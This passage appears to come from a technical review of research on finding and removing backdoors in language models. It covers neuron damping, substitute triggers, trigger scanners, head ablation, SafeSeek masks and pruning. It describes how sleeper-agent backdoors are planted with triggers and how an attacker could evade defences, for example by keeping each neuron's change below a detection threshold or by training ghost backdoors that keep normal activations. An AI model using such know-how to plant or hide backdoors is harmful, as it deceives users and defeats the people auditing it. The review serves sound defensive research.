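Deleting the neurons that DeCNIP selects, about one in a thousand, removed nearly all of each model's coding ability. Normal work evidently depends on these neurons, just as it depended on neuron C in the made-up road-sign network. Damping them works anyway because, within a narrow range, they are too weak for the backdoor to work but still strong enough for coding.

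Oddly, the models could code almost normally with the neurons at a tenth of their strength but hardly at all at a hundredth. Perhaps some of the selected neurons have activations so large that later layers can still use them at a tenth of their size. The threshold $\eta$ would favour such neurons because it requires a large absolute change. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to suppressing neurons that are essential for reasoning.

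The paper gives conflicting values for the factor used in its main experiments. Its table of settings lists 0.01, but the text calls 0.1 the default. The results for 0.1 match the main VPI results, so the main experiments must have used 0.1. Using the table's value of 0.01 would leave the model barely able to program.

A defender also has little room for error in choosing $\alpha$. For Qwen3, attack success is 4.72% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 41.67% at 0.25. The defender can tell from the model's usefulness when $\alpha$ is too low, but usefulness hardly changes between 0.1 and 1, so detecting that $\alpha$ is too high requires measuring attack success. The defender has to do this with the substitute triggers and hope that the planted trigger behaves similarly.

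Pruning without searching for the backdoor has given mixed results on chat models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried it on about 800 backdoored models with one to 70 billion parameters. Removing half the attention heads cut the average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. The pruned models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

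For backdoors that make answers negative in tone, removing half the heads or layers cut the backdoors' success rate from 46% to about 26%, but the MMLU score fell from 0.58 to 0.44. Removing 90% of the components left the models no better than guessing on MMLU, yet the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. The automated judge that decided which answers were negative may have misread the output of broken models. Still, these results give no sign that a slant in tone depends on fewer components than general knowledge does.

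### Backdoor or jailbreak?

The substitute triggers look nothing like the planted ones. Most are unreadable mixtures of code fragments and unrelated words, but they worked about as well as the planted triggers, with average success rates of 80.3% against 82.4% on Llama 2 and 67.2% against 64.6% on Qwen3. They could be other ways to activate the backdoor, or they could be jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules without any backdoor.

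Running the same search on unpoisoned copies of the five models would help settle this. If it found equally effective strings there, the strings would not be evidence of a backdoor. Li and colleagues report neither this test nor how often the poisoned models comply with harmful requests that contain no trigger.

That second omission makes one of Li and colleagues' findings hard to interpret. They cut each trigger into fragments and tried these on 50 harmful requests. With Llama 2, "BadMagic" succeeded 70% of the time and "Bad" 34%; "Discussing OpenAI" 66% and "Dis" 36%; and "Current year: 2024" 66% and "Cur" 30%. They conclude that many different strings can activate a backdoor, but the poisoned Llama 2 models might have answered about a third of harmful requests whatever came before them. On Qwen2.5, one fragment of "BadMagic" succeeded only 6% of the time, so that model at least can't have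 answered a third of the requests regardless of what preceded them.

*ToxScreen* gives reason to suspect that DeCNIP's search finds general jailbreaks, because poisoning often makes a model easier to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues added thousands of random tokens, one at a time, to harmful requests. In one poisoned Llama 3.1 model, half of these tokens had a success rate of at least 53%, although nobody had trained the model to respond to them. They also tried three gradient-based searches, including the one that inspired DeCNIP's. These searches found general jailbreak strings but never recovered a planted trigger.

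If DeCNIP's strings are jailbreaks too, it is surprising that the defence stops the planted triggers. DeCNIP used only the strings to choose which neurons to weaken, yet attack success with the planted triggers fell from 65.18% to 2.52%. The strings and the triggers must therefore depend on some of the same neurons. Perhaps these neurons belong to a general mechanism that makes a model treat a request as harmless. Weakening them would then block both jailbreaks and backdoors, and should also make an unpoisoned model harder to jailbreak. That would be useful, but it would not mean that DeCNIP had located a backdoor.

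Hughes and colleagues found one way to tell planted triggers from jailbreaks. Let $B$ measure how strongly the model represents refusal on an input $x$, and let $\theta$ be the weights of its last few layers. The matrix $\partial^2B/\partial\theta\,\partial x$ describes how changes in the input alter the effect of those weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures the strongest such effect. Each candidate string $c$ gets the score

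$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without }c)}.$$

Nearly all the planted triggers scored below 0.8, meaning they weakened the connection, while most jailbreak tokens scored higher. In a blog post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a search using this kind of measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Applying the score to DeCNIP's strings would show whether they behave more like triggers or jailbreaks.

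### Recovering the planted trigger

A defender who had the real trigger wouldn't need a substitute. If the trigger is a single token, the vocabulary search that Kurita and colleagues used can find it in chat models too. Hughes and colleagues ranked about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger by attack success, and the trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. In another it came 345th, behind hundreds of tokens that happened to jailbreak the model. Their list always included the trigger. A defender could ensure this for a single token by searching the whole vocabulary, but couldn't for a phrase. In *CSO-LLM*'s (2026) tests on text classifiers, several older methods sometimes recovered the token "mb" but did much worse on the phrase "Tell me seriously".

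Sleeper-agent models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) extracts memorised text from the model and searches it for triggers rather than guessing. According to AI News, it raised no false alarms on 13 harmless models. The DeCNIP experiments lack this kind of control. The scanner is designed for fixed triggers, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers could use context-dependent ones.

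Triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover this kind of trigger from a known planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Sometimes a defender can detect signs of a backdoor without finding its trigger. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes tests on two Llama 2 models whose trigger was an arbitrary string. The method couldn't recover the string, but the models differed most from a reference model on requests about topics such as cyberattacks and explosives. Those topics reveal what the attacker wanted, which is the information DeCNIP's search needs.

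### Planting a trigger on purpose

A defender can also get substitute triggers by training several new backdoors into the suspect model, an approach presented in *LLMBotomy* (Vörös, 2024) at the Black Hat Europe security conference. The defender then uses these triggers to find the neurons that the new backdoors depend on. The idea is that any older backdoor will use many of the same neurons.

Vörös located the neurons by combining two signs of importance, high activation and high gradient. He counted how often each neuron was important for the planted outputs and subtracted how often it was important for harmless text. This identified the neurons that mattered mainly for the backdoors, and he added random noise to them. Like DeCNIP, this method disturbs neurons without removing them.

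The numbers come from an earlier talk, *LLM Backdoor Activations Stick Together*, in which Vörös, Gelman and colleagues added noise to about two in every 100,000 neurons of Pythia, a family of open language models. Afterwards, the model reproduced only 1.7% of the words in the planted outputs, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 1.6%. For Llama 2, the figures were 5% and 3.5%. Adding noise to random neurons stopped the backdoors only by making the model useless.

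Gibberish also scores low on this measure, so a low score does not mean that the model is behaving normally again. In one example from the slides, the model was supposed to produce an instruction to delete a folder but produced a few disconnected letters and words instead. That is safer than the instruction but not a proper answer. DeCNIP's tests set a higher standard by measuring coding and conversation as well as attack success.

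LLMBotomy and DeCNIP both assume that the substitute backdoor and the real one share neurons. This seems most likely when the two produce the same behaviour. A substitute that deletes files may not lead a defender to the neurons of a backdoor that praises a politician. Kim and colleagues describe a later defence, BD-VAX, that also creates backdoored versions of the suspect model to find suspicious components and then fine-tunes the model. They note that such methods vary in effectiveness between models and attacks.

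### How realistic are the test backdoors?

Some of the backdoors in the DeCNIP experiments were unrealistic. After JailbreakEdit, Gemma 2 solved 0.98% of the coding problems, compared with about 60% after each of the other attacks. Nobody would have deployed a model that damaged. The success of safety fine-tuning on Gemma 2 and Qwen3 also suggests that their backdoors were much less durable than those in the original sleeper agents, which survived safety training.

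Hughes and colleagues think this is a general problem. They argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass an ordinary audit, which means the backdoor must preserve the model's abilities and normal behaviour. Their own backdoors often failed this test. Scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by between −7.5 and +10 points compared with clean controls, and many of the models became easier to jailbreak. They attribute these side effects to cheap fine-tuning, and argue that a defence that fails on such simple backdoors will probably fail on better ones, though success on the simple ones is less informative.

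Attempts to reproduce the sleeper agents show how much a backdoor's durability depends on the details of training. In one replication, researchers trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers failed to remove the backdoor from some of the larger models. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate removed it, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to write normally again. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor through both kinds of training. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also seemed to matter.

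In some of these runs, the backdoor disappeared early in fine-tuning and returned as it continued. A low attack success rate immediately after a defence is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor has been permanently removed. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune their repaired models to see whether the backdoors returned. Damping shrinks the weights to a tenth of their size but does not remove them, so later training could enlarge them again.

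They also report no test against an attacker who knows how DeCNIP works. Such an attacker could try to keep the change in every neuron below the threshold. With $\eta=1$, DeCNIP could select 1,000 neurons that a trigger raises by 1.2 each, but it would miss 3,000 neurons raised by 0.4 each, although the total change is the same. The attacker could also try to put more of the backdoor into the attention heads, which DeCNIP does not change.

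Backdoors of this kind may be hard to train. Hughes and colleagues tested what they call ghost backdoors, requiring the poisoned model's activations on trigger-free inputs to stay close to the original model's. For backdoors that suppress refusals, average attack success was only about 9%, compared with 39% without the restriction. For backdoors that make answers negative, it was still about 68%, excluding runs in which training had broken the model. Backdoors that slant answers thus seem easier to hide, and DeCNIP isn't designed to find them because it searches for compliance with harmful requests.

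## Cutting out backdoor components when the trigger is known

Researchers who plant a backdoor know the real trigger, so unlike DeCNIP, they don't need to search for a substitute. Their experiments are therefore the most favourable test of whether a backdoor is contained in a few components that a defender could remove. The experiments have less practical value, because a defender who knows the trigger could block inputs that contain it or fine-tune the model to answer them normally. Defenders sometimes find the trigger, for example with the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues.

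### Ranking heads by what they can cause

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads behind three backdoors in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the first, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model answer every request with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." In the second, the word "SUDO" made it comply with harmful requests. The third used lines from Shakespeare to make it mislabel news articles. The researchers planted each backdoor by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, with a poisoning rate of 10%.

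Detecting these triggers inside the model was easy. From the first layer on, a small classifier that read one layer's activations could tell triggered prompts from clean ones 90% to 100% of the time. Finding the heads responsible took more work. For each head $h$, they averaged its output over many triggered prompts, giving $\bar a_h$. They then ran a clean prompt $x$, replaced the head's output with $\bar a_h$, and measured how much likelier the planted answer $y'$ became:

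$$\mathrm{CIE}(h)=P(y'\mid x,\;a_h=\bar a_h)^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect, and $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The root turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.001, for example, has an average of about 0.5. If the replacement raises the probability to 0.028, the average becomes 0.7 and the head scores 0.2. Most heads scored close to zero.

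They then set the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero and tested the model on triggered prompts. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Model | Planted behaviour | No heads removed | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | fixed refusal | 100 | 100 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 |
| Llama 2 | harmful compliance | 75.78 | 39.84 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 |
| Llama 2 | wrong news label | 100 | 98.39 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 |
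| Qwen2.5 | fixed refusal | 100 | 88.28 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 |
| Qwen2.5 | harmful compliance | 78.91 | 73.44 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 |
| Qwen2.5 | wrong news label | 91.94 | 90.32 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 |

According to the paper's abstract, removing about 3% of heads (32 of Llama 2's 1,024) cuts attack success by over 90%. That is true of two of the six backdoors, both in Llama 2. The abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version listed by ICML, includes the same claim.

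The difficulty arises partly because the score measures whether a head can start the backdoor, while removal tests whether the backdoor can work without that head. Suppose ten heads each add 0.3 to a refusal score and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 1. Removing six heads leaves 1.2, so the model still refuses. Removing a seventh leaves 0.9, and the backdoor stops working. Attack success would stay flat and then fall suddenly, much as it does for the wrong news labels in Llama 2.

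For the fixed refusal in Qwen2.5, attack success rose from 82.42% to 90.62% as the number of removed heads went from 16 to 32, which redundancy can't explain. With 256 test prompts, a rise of eight points is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps some of the additional heads had been suppressing the refusal.

### Refusals in other words

Yu and colleagues counted the fixed-refusal attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact planted sentence. A model that writes gibberish, or "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", therefore counts as free of the backdoor.

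A later replication of the fixed-refusal experiments tested both models on 256 new requests. It checked for the planted sentence and also used Gemini 3 Flash to classify every answer as good, strange, wrong or refused. In a hand check of 280 answers, Gemini was right 95.4% of the time, about as often as the person checking it.

Matching the exact sentence gave results close to the original ones. With 32 heads removed from Llama 2, attack success by this measure was 65.23%, but the model was refusing about 99% of the triggered requests. In 58 of the 256 answers, it used some version of "We are sorry". Removing the heads therefore worked about 1% of the time, compared with the roughly 30% suggested by the original experiment.

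Removing heads from Qwen2.5 brought back some good answers but also led to more wrong ones. Both models also got worse on requests without the trigger and began to refuse harmless requests. In Qwen2.5, this damage started when the second head was removed. No number of removed heads gave either model the benefit without the harm.

The measure for harmful compliance errs in the other direction. It counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases, so gibberish counts as a success. Breaking the model would therefore not make the removal look good, which makes the fall to 3.52% in Llama 2 more convincing. But a model that had started refusing everything would get a perfect score, and the original experiments did not test ordinary answers.

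Yu and colleagues also tried steering, which changes the model's activations without removing weights. They summed the same 32 heads' average outputs on triggered inputs and subtracted the resulting vector from the activations at one layer. Measured by exact match, this was far more effective than removing the heads. The success rate of the fixed-refusal backdoor fell from 100% to 4.69% in Llama 2 and to 25.00% in Qwen2.5. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads left it at about 90%.

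The replication judged steering by how many good answers it restored:

$$\text{remaining effect}=1-\frac{\text{good answers after the repair}}{\text{good answers expected without the trigger}}.$$

Llama 2 gave good answers to 65.63% of requests without the trigger and 30.47% with the trigger and steering, so the remaining effect is $1-30.47/65.63$, or 53.6%. For Qwen2.5 it is $1-20.70/73.83$, or 72.0%. By this measure, steering removed only 46% of the backdoor's effect in Llama 2 and 28% in Qwen2.5, compared with the 95% and 75% it had seemed to remove.

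This formula doesn't distinguish a surviving backdoor from damage done by the repair, because a model that produced only nonsense would score 100%. It is reasonable for a user who wants a working model, but less useful for finding the backdoor.

Matching one sentence also led to the wrong choice of layer for steering. In Llama 2, this method favoured layer 20, where 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Steering at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

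A drop in attack success can also be misleading for classifiers. In *Don't Shift the Trigger*, Zhao et al. (2026) found that after a defence trains a text classifier to unlearn the planted response, the trigger may start pushing texts towards a different wrong label. Attack success counts only the original target label, so it falls even though the trigger still causes errors.

### Learning which units to cut

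*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) chooses all the components together instead of ranking them one by one. (Miao Yu is the first author of both papers.) It gives each unit of the network a switch and uses gradients to learn which switches to turn off. A unit is one output of any weight matrix, including those inside attention heads, so Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 million units.

Like invertible masks for image networks, SafeSeek learns two masks, but it trains them with the real trigger. One mask should leave a clean model, $G_{\mathrm{clean}}$, and the other should isolate a backdoor circuit, $C$, meaning a small set of units that can produce the planted behaviour alone. Let $G$ be the backdoored model, $x$ a clean prompt, $t(x)$ the same prompt with the trigger, $y$ the planted answer, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as an output departs from its target. The clean mask minimises

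$$\ell\big(G_{\mathrm{clean}}(x),\,G(x)\big)+\ell\big(G_{\mathrm{clean}}(t(x)),\,G(x)\big).$$

The first term keeps the answers to ordinary prompts as they were. The second makes the model answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent. The backdoor mask minimises

$$-\ell\big(C(x),\,G(x)\big)+\ell\big(C(t(x)),\,y\big),$$

so the circuit has to give the planted answer when the trigger is present and must not behave normally when it is absent.

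A third loss keeps the cuts and the circuit small. With the weights used in the main experiments, each unit incurs one of four penalties:

| In the clean model? | In the backdoor circuit? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0 |
| no | no | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 5.5 |
| yes | yes | 6 |

A unit adds no penalty if it stays in the clean model and out of the circuit, so cutting it has to improve the answers enough to offset a penalty of 0.5. Training used 100 examples and took about half an hour.

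The team tested SafeSeek on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. A three-word nonsense phrase triggered a fixed refusal, the string "cf" triggered harmful compliance, and a poetic style triggered wrong news labels. The table gives attack success as a percentage before and after the cut, first on the dataset used to plant the backdoor and then on a different one.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Units removed | Original dataset | New dataset |
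|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | fixed refusal | 0.42% | 100 → 0.0 | 100 → 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | harmful compliance | 0.13% | 90.6 → 5.5 | 96.1 → 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | wrong news label | 0.14% | 100 → 15.2 | 100 → 30.1 |
| Qwen3 | fixed refusal | 0.18% | 98.8 → 1.2 | 99.6 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3 | harmful compliance | 0.13% | 85.6 → 6.3 | 89.5 → 6.3 |
| Qwen3 | wrong news label | 0.08% | 100 → 10.9 | 100 → 6.6 |

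In the first row, Llama 3.1 kept just over 99% of its average score on three general tests. Its score fell from 72.5% to 72.0% on grade-school maths and from 68.8% to 67.2% on broad knowledge, and rose from 56.6% to 57.0% on common-sense completion.

This cut got the model to answer triggered prompts, whereas removing the top-ranked heads had only changed the wording of its refusal. Yu and colleagues also measured ROUGE, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and a reference answer, which would be low for a reworded refusal. On triggered prompts from the new dataset, the score rose from 3.5% to 45.5%, about the same as the 44.9% of a Llama 3.1 model without the backdoor.

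They also caught one false success in their own results. When they trained the masks without a technique for handling on-off switches, attack success fell to 0.0%, but the maths score also fell to 0.0% and the knowledge score fell to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

One version of SafeSeek removes only whole heads, so it can be compared with the head ranking. Removing 3.61% of Llama 3.1's heads, or about 37, reduced the success of the fixed refusal from 100% to 6.6%, or 14.4% on the new dataset, without lowering the maths score. Removing nearly as many top-ranked heads from Llama 2 had left attack success at 69.53%, even by the lenient measure. The models and trigger phrases differ, but this suggests that choosing heads jointly can stop a backdoor that survives the removal of heads ranked individually.

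### Has the mask found the backdoor?

SafeSeek trains its clean mask on triggered prompts paired with normal answers. A defender could use the same pairs to fine-tune the backdoor away. Unlike fine-tuning, SafeSeek can only delete units, but fitting 1.4 million switches to 100 examples still leaves it a lot of freedom. It might delete units that stop the planted answer without removing the ones that carry the backdoor.

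A hypothetical model refuses when its refusal score exceeds 5. Some ordinary units add 3 to the score on every prompt, a harmful request adds another 3, and the trigger adds 4.

| Prompt | Score before the cut | Score after cutting the ordinary units |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3: answers | 0: answers |
| Harmless, with trigger | 7: refuses | 4: answers |
| Harmful | 6: refuses | 3: answers |

Attack success falls from 100% to zero, and the model still answers harmless requests. But the trigger still adds 4, and the model can no longer refuse harmful requests.

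In a separate SafeSeek experiment, Yu and colleagues trained masks to remove Llama 3.1's ordinary refusals, and cutting 0.32% of its units made it comply with 96.1% of harmful requests. The cut that stopped the planted refusal was larger, at 0.42%, so it could have removed ordinary refusals too. The general tests that followed covered maths, knowledge and common sense, so they would not have detected this. Running a few hundred harmful requests through the repaired model would be an easy way to check.

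This shortcut can't explain the results for harmful compliance, where the mask had to restore refusals. A general increase in refusals could produce those results, but the model's scores on the general tests make a large increase unlikely.

The two masks also differ in size, which is another reason for doubt. The backdoor circuit for the fixed refusal in Llama 3.1 contained about 1.7% of the units. Used alone, it produced the planted answer for every triggered prompt and almost never for a clean one. If the 0.42% of units that SafeSeek cut were the backdoor, most of them should lie inside this circuit.

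The published figures suggest that most of the units cut are not in the circuit. The circuit leaves out 98.3% of the model's units, and its overlap with the clean model leaves out 98.30%, so the circuit is 1.7% of the model and the overlap is 1.70%. This implies that almost the whole circuit is still in the clean model, although Yu and colleagues take the 98.30% as evidence that the circuit is separate from normal abilities. Allowing for rounding, at most 0.055% of the model's units can be both in the circuit and among those cut, which is about an eighth of the units cut.

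So the units that can produce the backdoor on their own are mostly different from the units whose removal stops it. The two findings are compatible because a circuit may behave differently when it runs alongside the other 98% of the network. "The backdoor circuit" can therefore refer to either set of units, and SafeSeek removed only a small part of the circuit it had isolated.

Tests on new datasets, using new questions with the same kind of trigger, rule out the simpler worry that the mask had merely memorised its 100 training prompts. Performance carried over well in five of the six cases. The exception was the poetic style in Llama 3.1, where attack success was 15.2% on the original news articles and 30.1% on another collection, so some of that repair was probably specific to the training articles. A harder test would be to plant two triggers for the same behaviour, train the mask on one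 and try it on the other.

A measure from *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) could also help to separate the two possibilities. It compares a poisoned model with a clean one, each with and without the trigger. Let $g$ be the margin by which a model prefers the planted answer over the correct one. The backdoor's own contribution is then the interaction

$$I=(g_{\text{poisoned, trigger}}-g_{\text{poisoned, no trigger}})-(g_{\text{clean, trigger}}-g_{\text{clean, no trigger}}).$$

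Subtracting the clean model's difference removes any effect the trigger would have without a backdoor. In the made-up example, if $g$ is the refusal score and the trigger has no effect on the clean model, $I$ is 4 both before and after the cut, even though attack success falls to zero. A cut that removed the backdoor would bring $I$ close to zero.

The SafeSeek backdoors were also not hard to remove. Standard lightweight fine-tuning reduced the success rate of Llama 3.1's fixed-refusal backdoor to 0.0%, as the mask did. The mask's advantage was that it did less damage, keeping the maths score at 72.0% while fine-tuning lowered it to 68.8%.

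### A single head in Qwen2.5

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Collapse* that altering one attention head can have a large effect. Several of them had also worked on the head-ranking experiments, and they used the same version of Qwen2.5 and nearly the same trigger, "Current year 2024". Altering one head in the most sensitive layer cut attack success by 39.8% to 43.2%, depending on the head, and by 38.2% to 60.2% for two triggers planted later. In the head-ranking experiments, by contrast, zeroing the top one or two heads had left the fixed refusal at 100%.

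They altered a head by making it attend equally to every token up to the current one. The head still passes information along but no longer favours some tokens over others. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a trigger token with a value of 10, and all other tokens have a value of zero, its output is 9. Zeroing the head reduces this to 0, and uniform attention over 20 tokens reduces it to 0.5. Both operations remove all or nearly all of the trigger's signal, so the type of ablation alone probably doesn't explain such different results.

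The narrow range is also odd. If one head carried the trigger, altering it should have had a large effect and altering its neighbours almost none, but each head in the layer seemed to matter about equally. One possible reason is that groups of seven heads in Qwen2.5 share a key matrix, which is one of the matrices that Lin and colleagues scaled down. If they changed the shared matrix itself, altering a single head would have flattened the attention of all seven.

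The planted behaviours differed too. In their main example, the trigger made the model begin its answer with "Aha". Nothing in the model's ordinary training supports that behaviour, so a small disturbance might break it. Chat models already refuse readily, though, and many routes through the network can lead to a refusal.

Lin and colleagues ran this experiment to explain a defence that doesn't require the trigger. The defender plants new backdoors in the suspect model, which tends to make the old one produce the same response, and then fine-tunes that response away. After the planting stage, altering a single head cut the original backdoor's success by between 72.4% and 99.2%, and the most sensitive layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4. Further training can therefore change where a backdoor is and how concentrated it is, so a map of its components may be out of date after the next round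 of fine-tuning.

### Detecting the trigger without controlling the backdoor

A component can respond strongly to a trigger and still have little effect on the model's output. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined this in *LLM Forensics* using Gaperon, a family of English-French models with a harmless backdoor planted during pretraining. One three-word phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

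They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j h_j d_j.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, and $h_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. To remove a feature, the researchers set its $h_j$ to zero and put the rebuilt vector back into the model.

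Rebuilding the vector always introduces errors, which alone might stop the backdoor. So they first rebuilt it with every feature in place, and counted a removal only if the model still switched language at least half the time with this full rebuild. The experiments that zeroed heads had no comparable control for general damage.

The contrast was clearest at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, where one feature of the attention output detected the French trigger with no misses or false alarms, but removing the selected features from that output did nothing to stop the switch to French. Removing features from the residual stream at the same layer, the running total to which every head and feed-forward layer adds its output, cut the rate of French answers from 82% to 3% and the rate of German answers from 92% to zero.

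At layer 31, a gradient-based attribution method identified the top French features as drivers of the behaviour. Removing them did not lower the French rate, which was 71% before and 77% after. Antoun and colleagues explain that the output language is already determined by that layer, and the features only reflect it. Any pruning method that picks components by their gradients, or by how much their activations change when a trigger is present, could likewise select components that don't cause the behaviour.

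The best results came from many training runs with different settings, so a defender shouldn't expect to find such features at the first attempt. Knowing the trigger also helped. When the autoencoder's training data contained no triggers, the rebuilt vectors at layer 15 stopped most of the language switching before anyone had removed a feature. The researchers could still find features that made the model write French, but they couldn't trace how the trigger led to those features. At layer 26, removing features only reduced French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%.

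Removing a direction differs from pruning because many heads and neurons can contribute to one direction. Suppose 200 neurons each add 0.05 to the trigger's signal, for a total of 10. Removing the direction eliminates the whole signal, whereas deleting 20 of the neurons leaves 9. A backdoor can therefore lie along one direction but be spread over too many components for pruning to remove it cleanly. This may be why steering with the outputs of 32 heads restored 46% of Llama 2's good answers, while deleting the same heads restored almost none.

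### Why the studies disagree

How researchers choose the components seems to matter most. The head ranking tests each head separately and averages its output only at the last token of the prompt, so it can easily miss heads that act at earlier tokens. In an earlier study of Gaperon, which Antoun and colleagues summarise, the early heads combined the trigger's three words at the position of the last one. The middle layers then carried the signal forward, and the final feed-forward layer turned it into French. A ranking based on the end of the prompt would favour heads that help write the answer over heads that recognise the trigger, unless the trigger came last.

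The results may depend partly on the model. By the original measures, removing 32 heads weakened all three backdoors less in Qwen2.5 than in Llama 2. But for the fixed refusal, the replication found that removing heads restored some good answers in Qwen2.5 and almost none in Llama 2. Yu and colleagues suspect that shared weights between heads made their steering less effective in Qwen2.5. Heads in Llama 3.1 also share weights, though, and SafeSeek's head-only mask worked on that model, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

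The location of a backdoor may also depend on the kind of attack. He, Zhang and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* that different attacks affect different components of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so there may be no general answer to where backdoors are.

Then there is the way the attacker planted the backdoor. The head-ranking and SafeSeek experiments both used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction:

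$$W'=W+BA.$$

In these experiments, $B$ had 16 columns and $A$ had 16 rows, so the correction to each matrix depends on at most 16 directions in the input. But it usually changes every row of the matrix a little, and each row belongs to a different unit. The backdoor can therefore be confined to a few directions and still involve almost every unit. Deleting a unit would remove its small part of the backdoor along with all of its original function.

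Pretraining gives a backdoor much more time to become part of the components the model normally uses. Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger heads in Gaperon overlap with the heads for output language. Disrupting the whole path of the French trigger weakened the backdoor but could also damage normal abilities. SafeSeek caused very little damage when cutting out backdoors planted through brief fine-tuning. None of these studies planted the same backdoor in both ways and then cut it out with the same method, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from how the backdoors were planted and how much from how they were cut out.

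## What ordinary compression does to hidden weaknesses

Pruning a language model just to save memory or time might also make it more secure. It removes parts that the model doesn't seem to need, and these might include those that store memorised passages or make the model susceptible to jailbreaks. The defender would then benefit without having to find a trigger or any suspicious components.

### Three ways to score a weight

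Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It works badly on large language models because a few of their internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of those features can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a score called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

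$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2 .$$

Here $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input $j$ over every token in the calibration data, a small sample of text that the user runs through the model. A made-up output with three weights, and calibration data of only two tokens, gives these scores:

| Weight | Input, first token | Input, second token | Input norm | Wanda score |
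|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 12 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |

Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight first, which changes the output by 1.6 on the first token and 1.2 on the second. Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight first, which changes the output by only 0.3 and 0.4. A weight's Wanda score equals the size of the output change that removing that weight alone would cause, taken over all the calibration tokens. Wanda compares each weight only with the others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights.

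SparseGPT, an earlier and slower method, also takes account of correlations between inputs. Its score is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{W_{ij}^2}{\big[(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. If the inputs are uncorrelated and $\lambda$ is zero, this is the square of the Wanda score. SparseGPT then adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. In the example, the second input is always half the third, so SparseGPT could delete 0.5, change −0.8 to −0.55 and leave the output exactly as it was.

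Removing half the weights from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA lowered its average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 54.9% with SparseGPT, 54.2% with Wanda and 46.9% with magnitude pruning. The 65-billion-parameter version lost almost no accuracy with Wanda.

Zeroing weights doesn't necessarily save memory. When von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) zeroed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in *UniComp*, the file stayed at 15 gigabytes, presumably because it still stored the zeros. Speed hardly changed either, unless the zeros followed a pattern known as 2:4, which some graphics cards can exploit because two weights in every group of four neighbours are zero.

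None of the three scores measures safety. Wanda and SparseGPT preserve the model's behaviour on the calibration text, which is usually ordinary prose. Ordinary pruning had already done poorly at removing planted backdoors in the DeCNIP comparison. Hughes and colleagues did cut the success rate of refusal-suppressing backdoors to about 2% by removing individual weights throughout the model, but the MMLU score dropped to about 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

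### Memorised text

A training passage is extractable if a model, given the passage's opening tokens, continues it exactly. In a short workshop paper, *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) measured how pruning affects extractability in Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They tested 5,000 training sequences with openings of 50 to 500 tokens, always taking the model's most likely next token.

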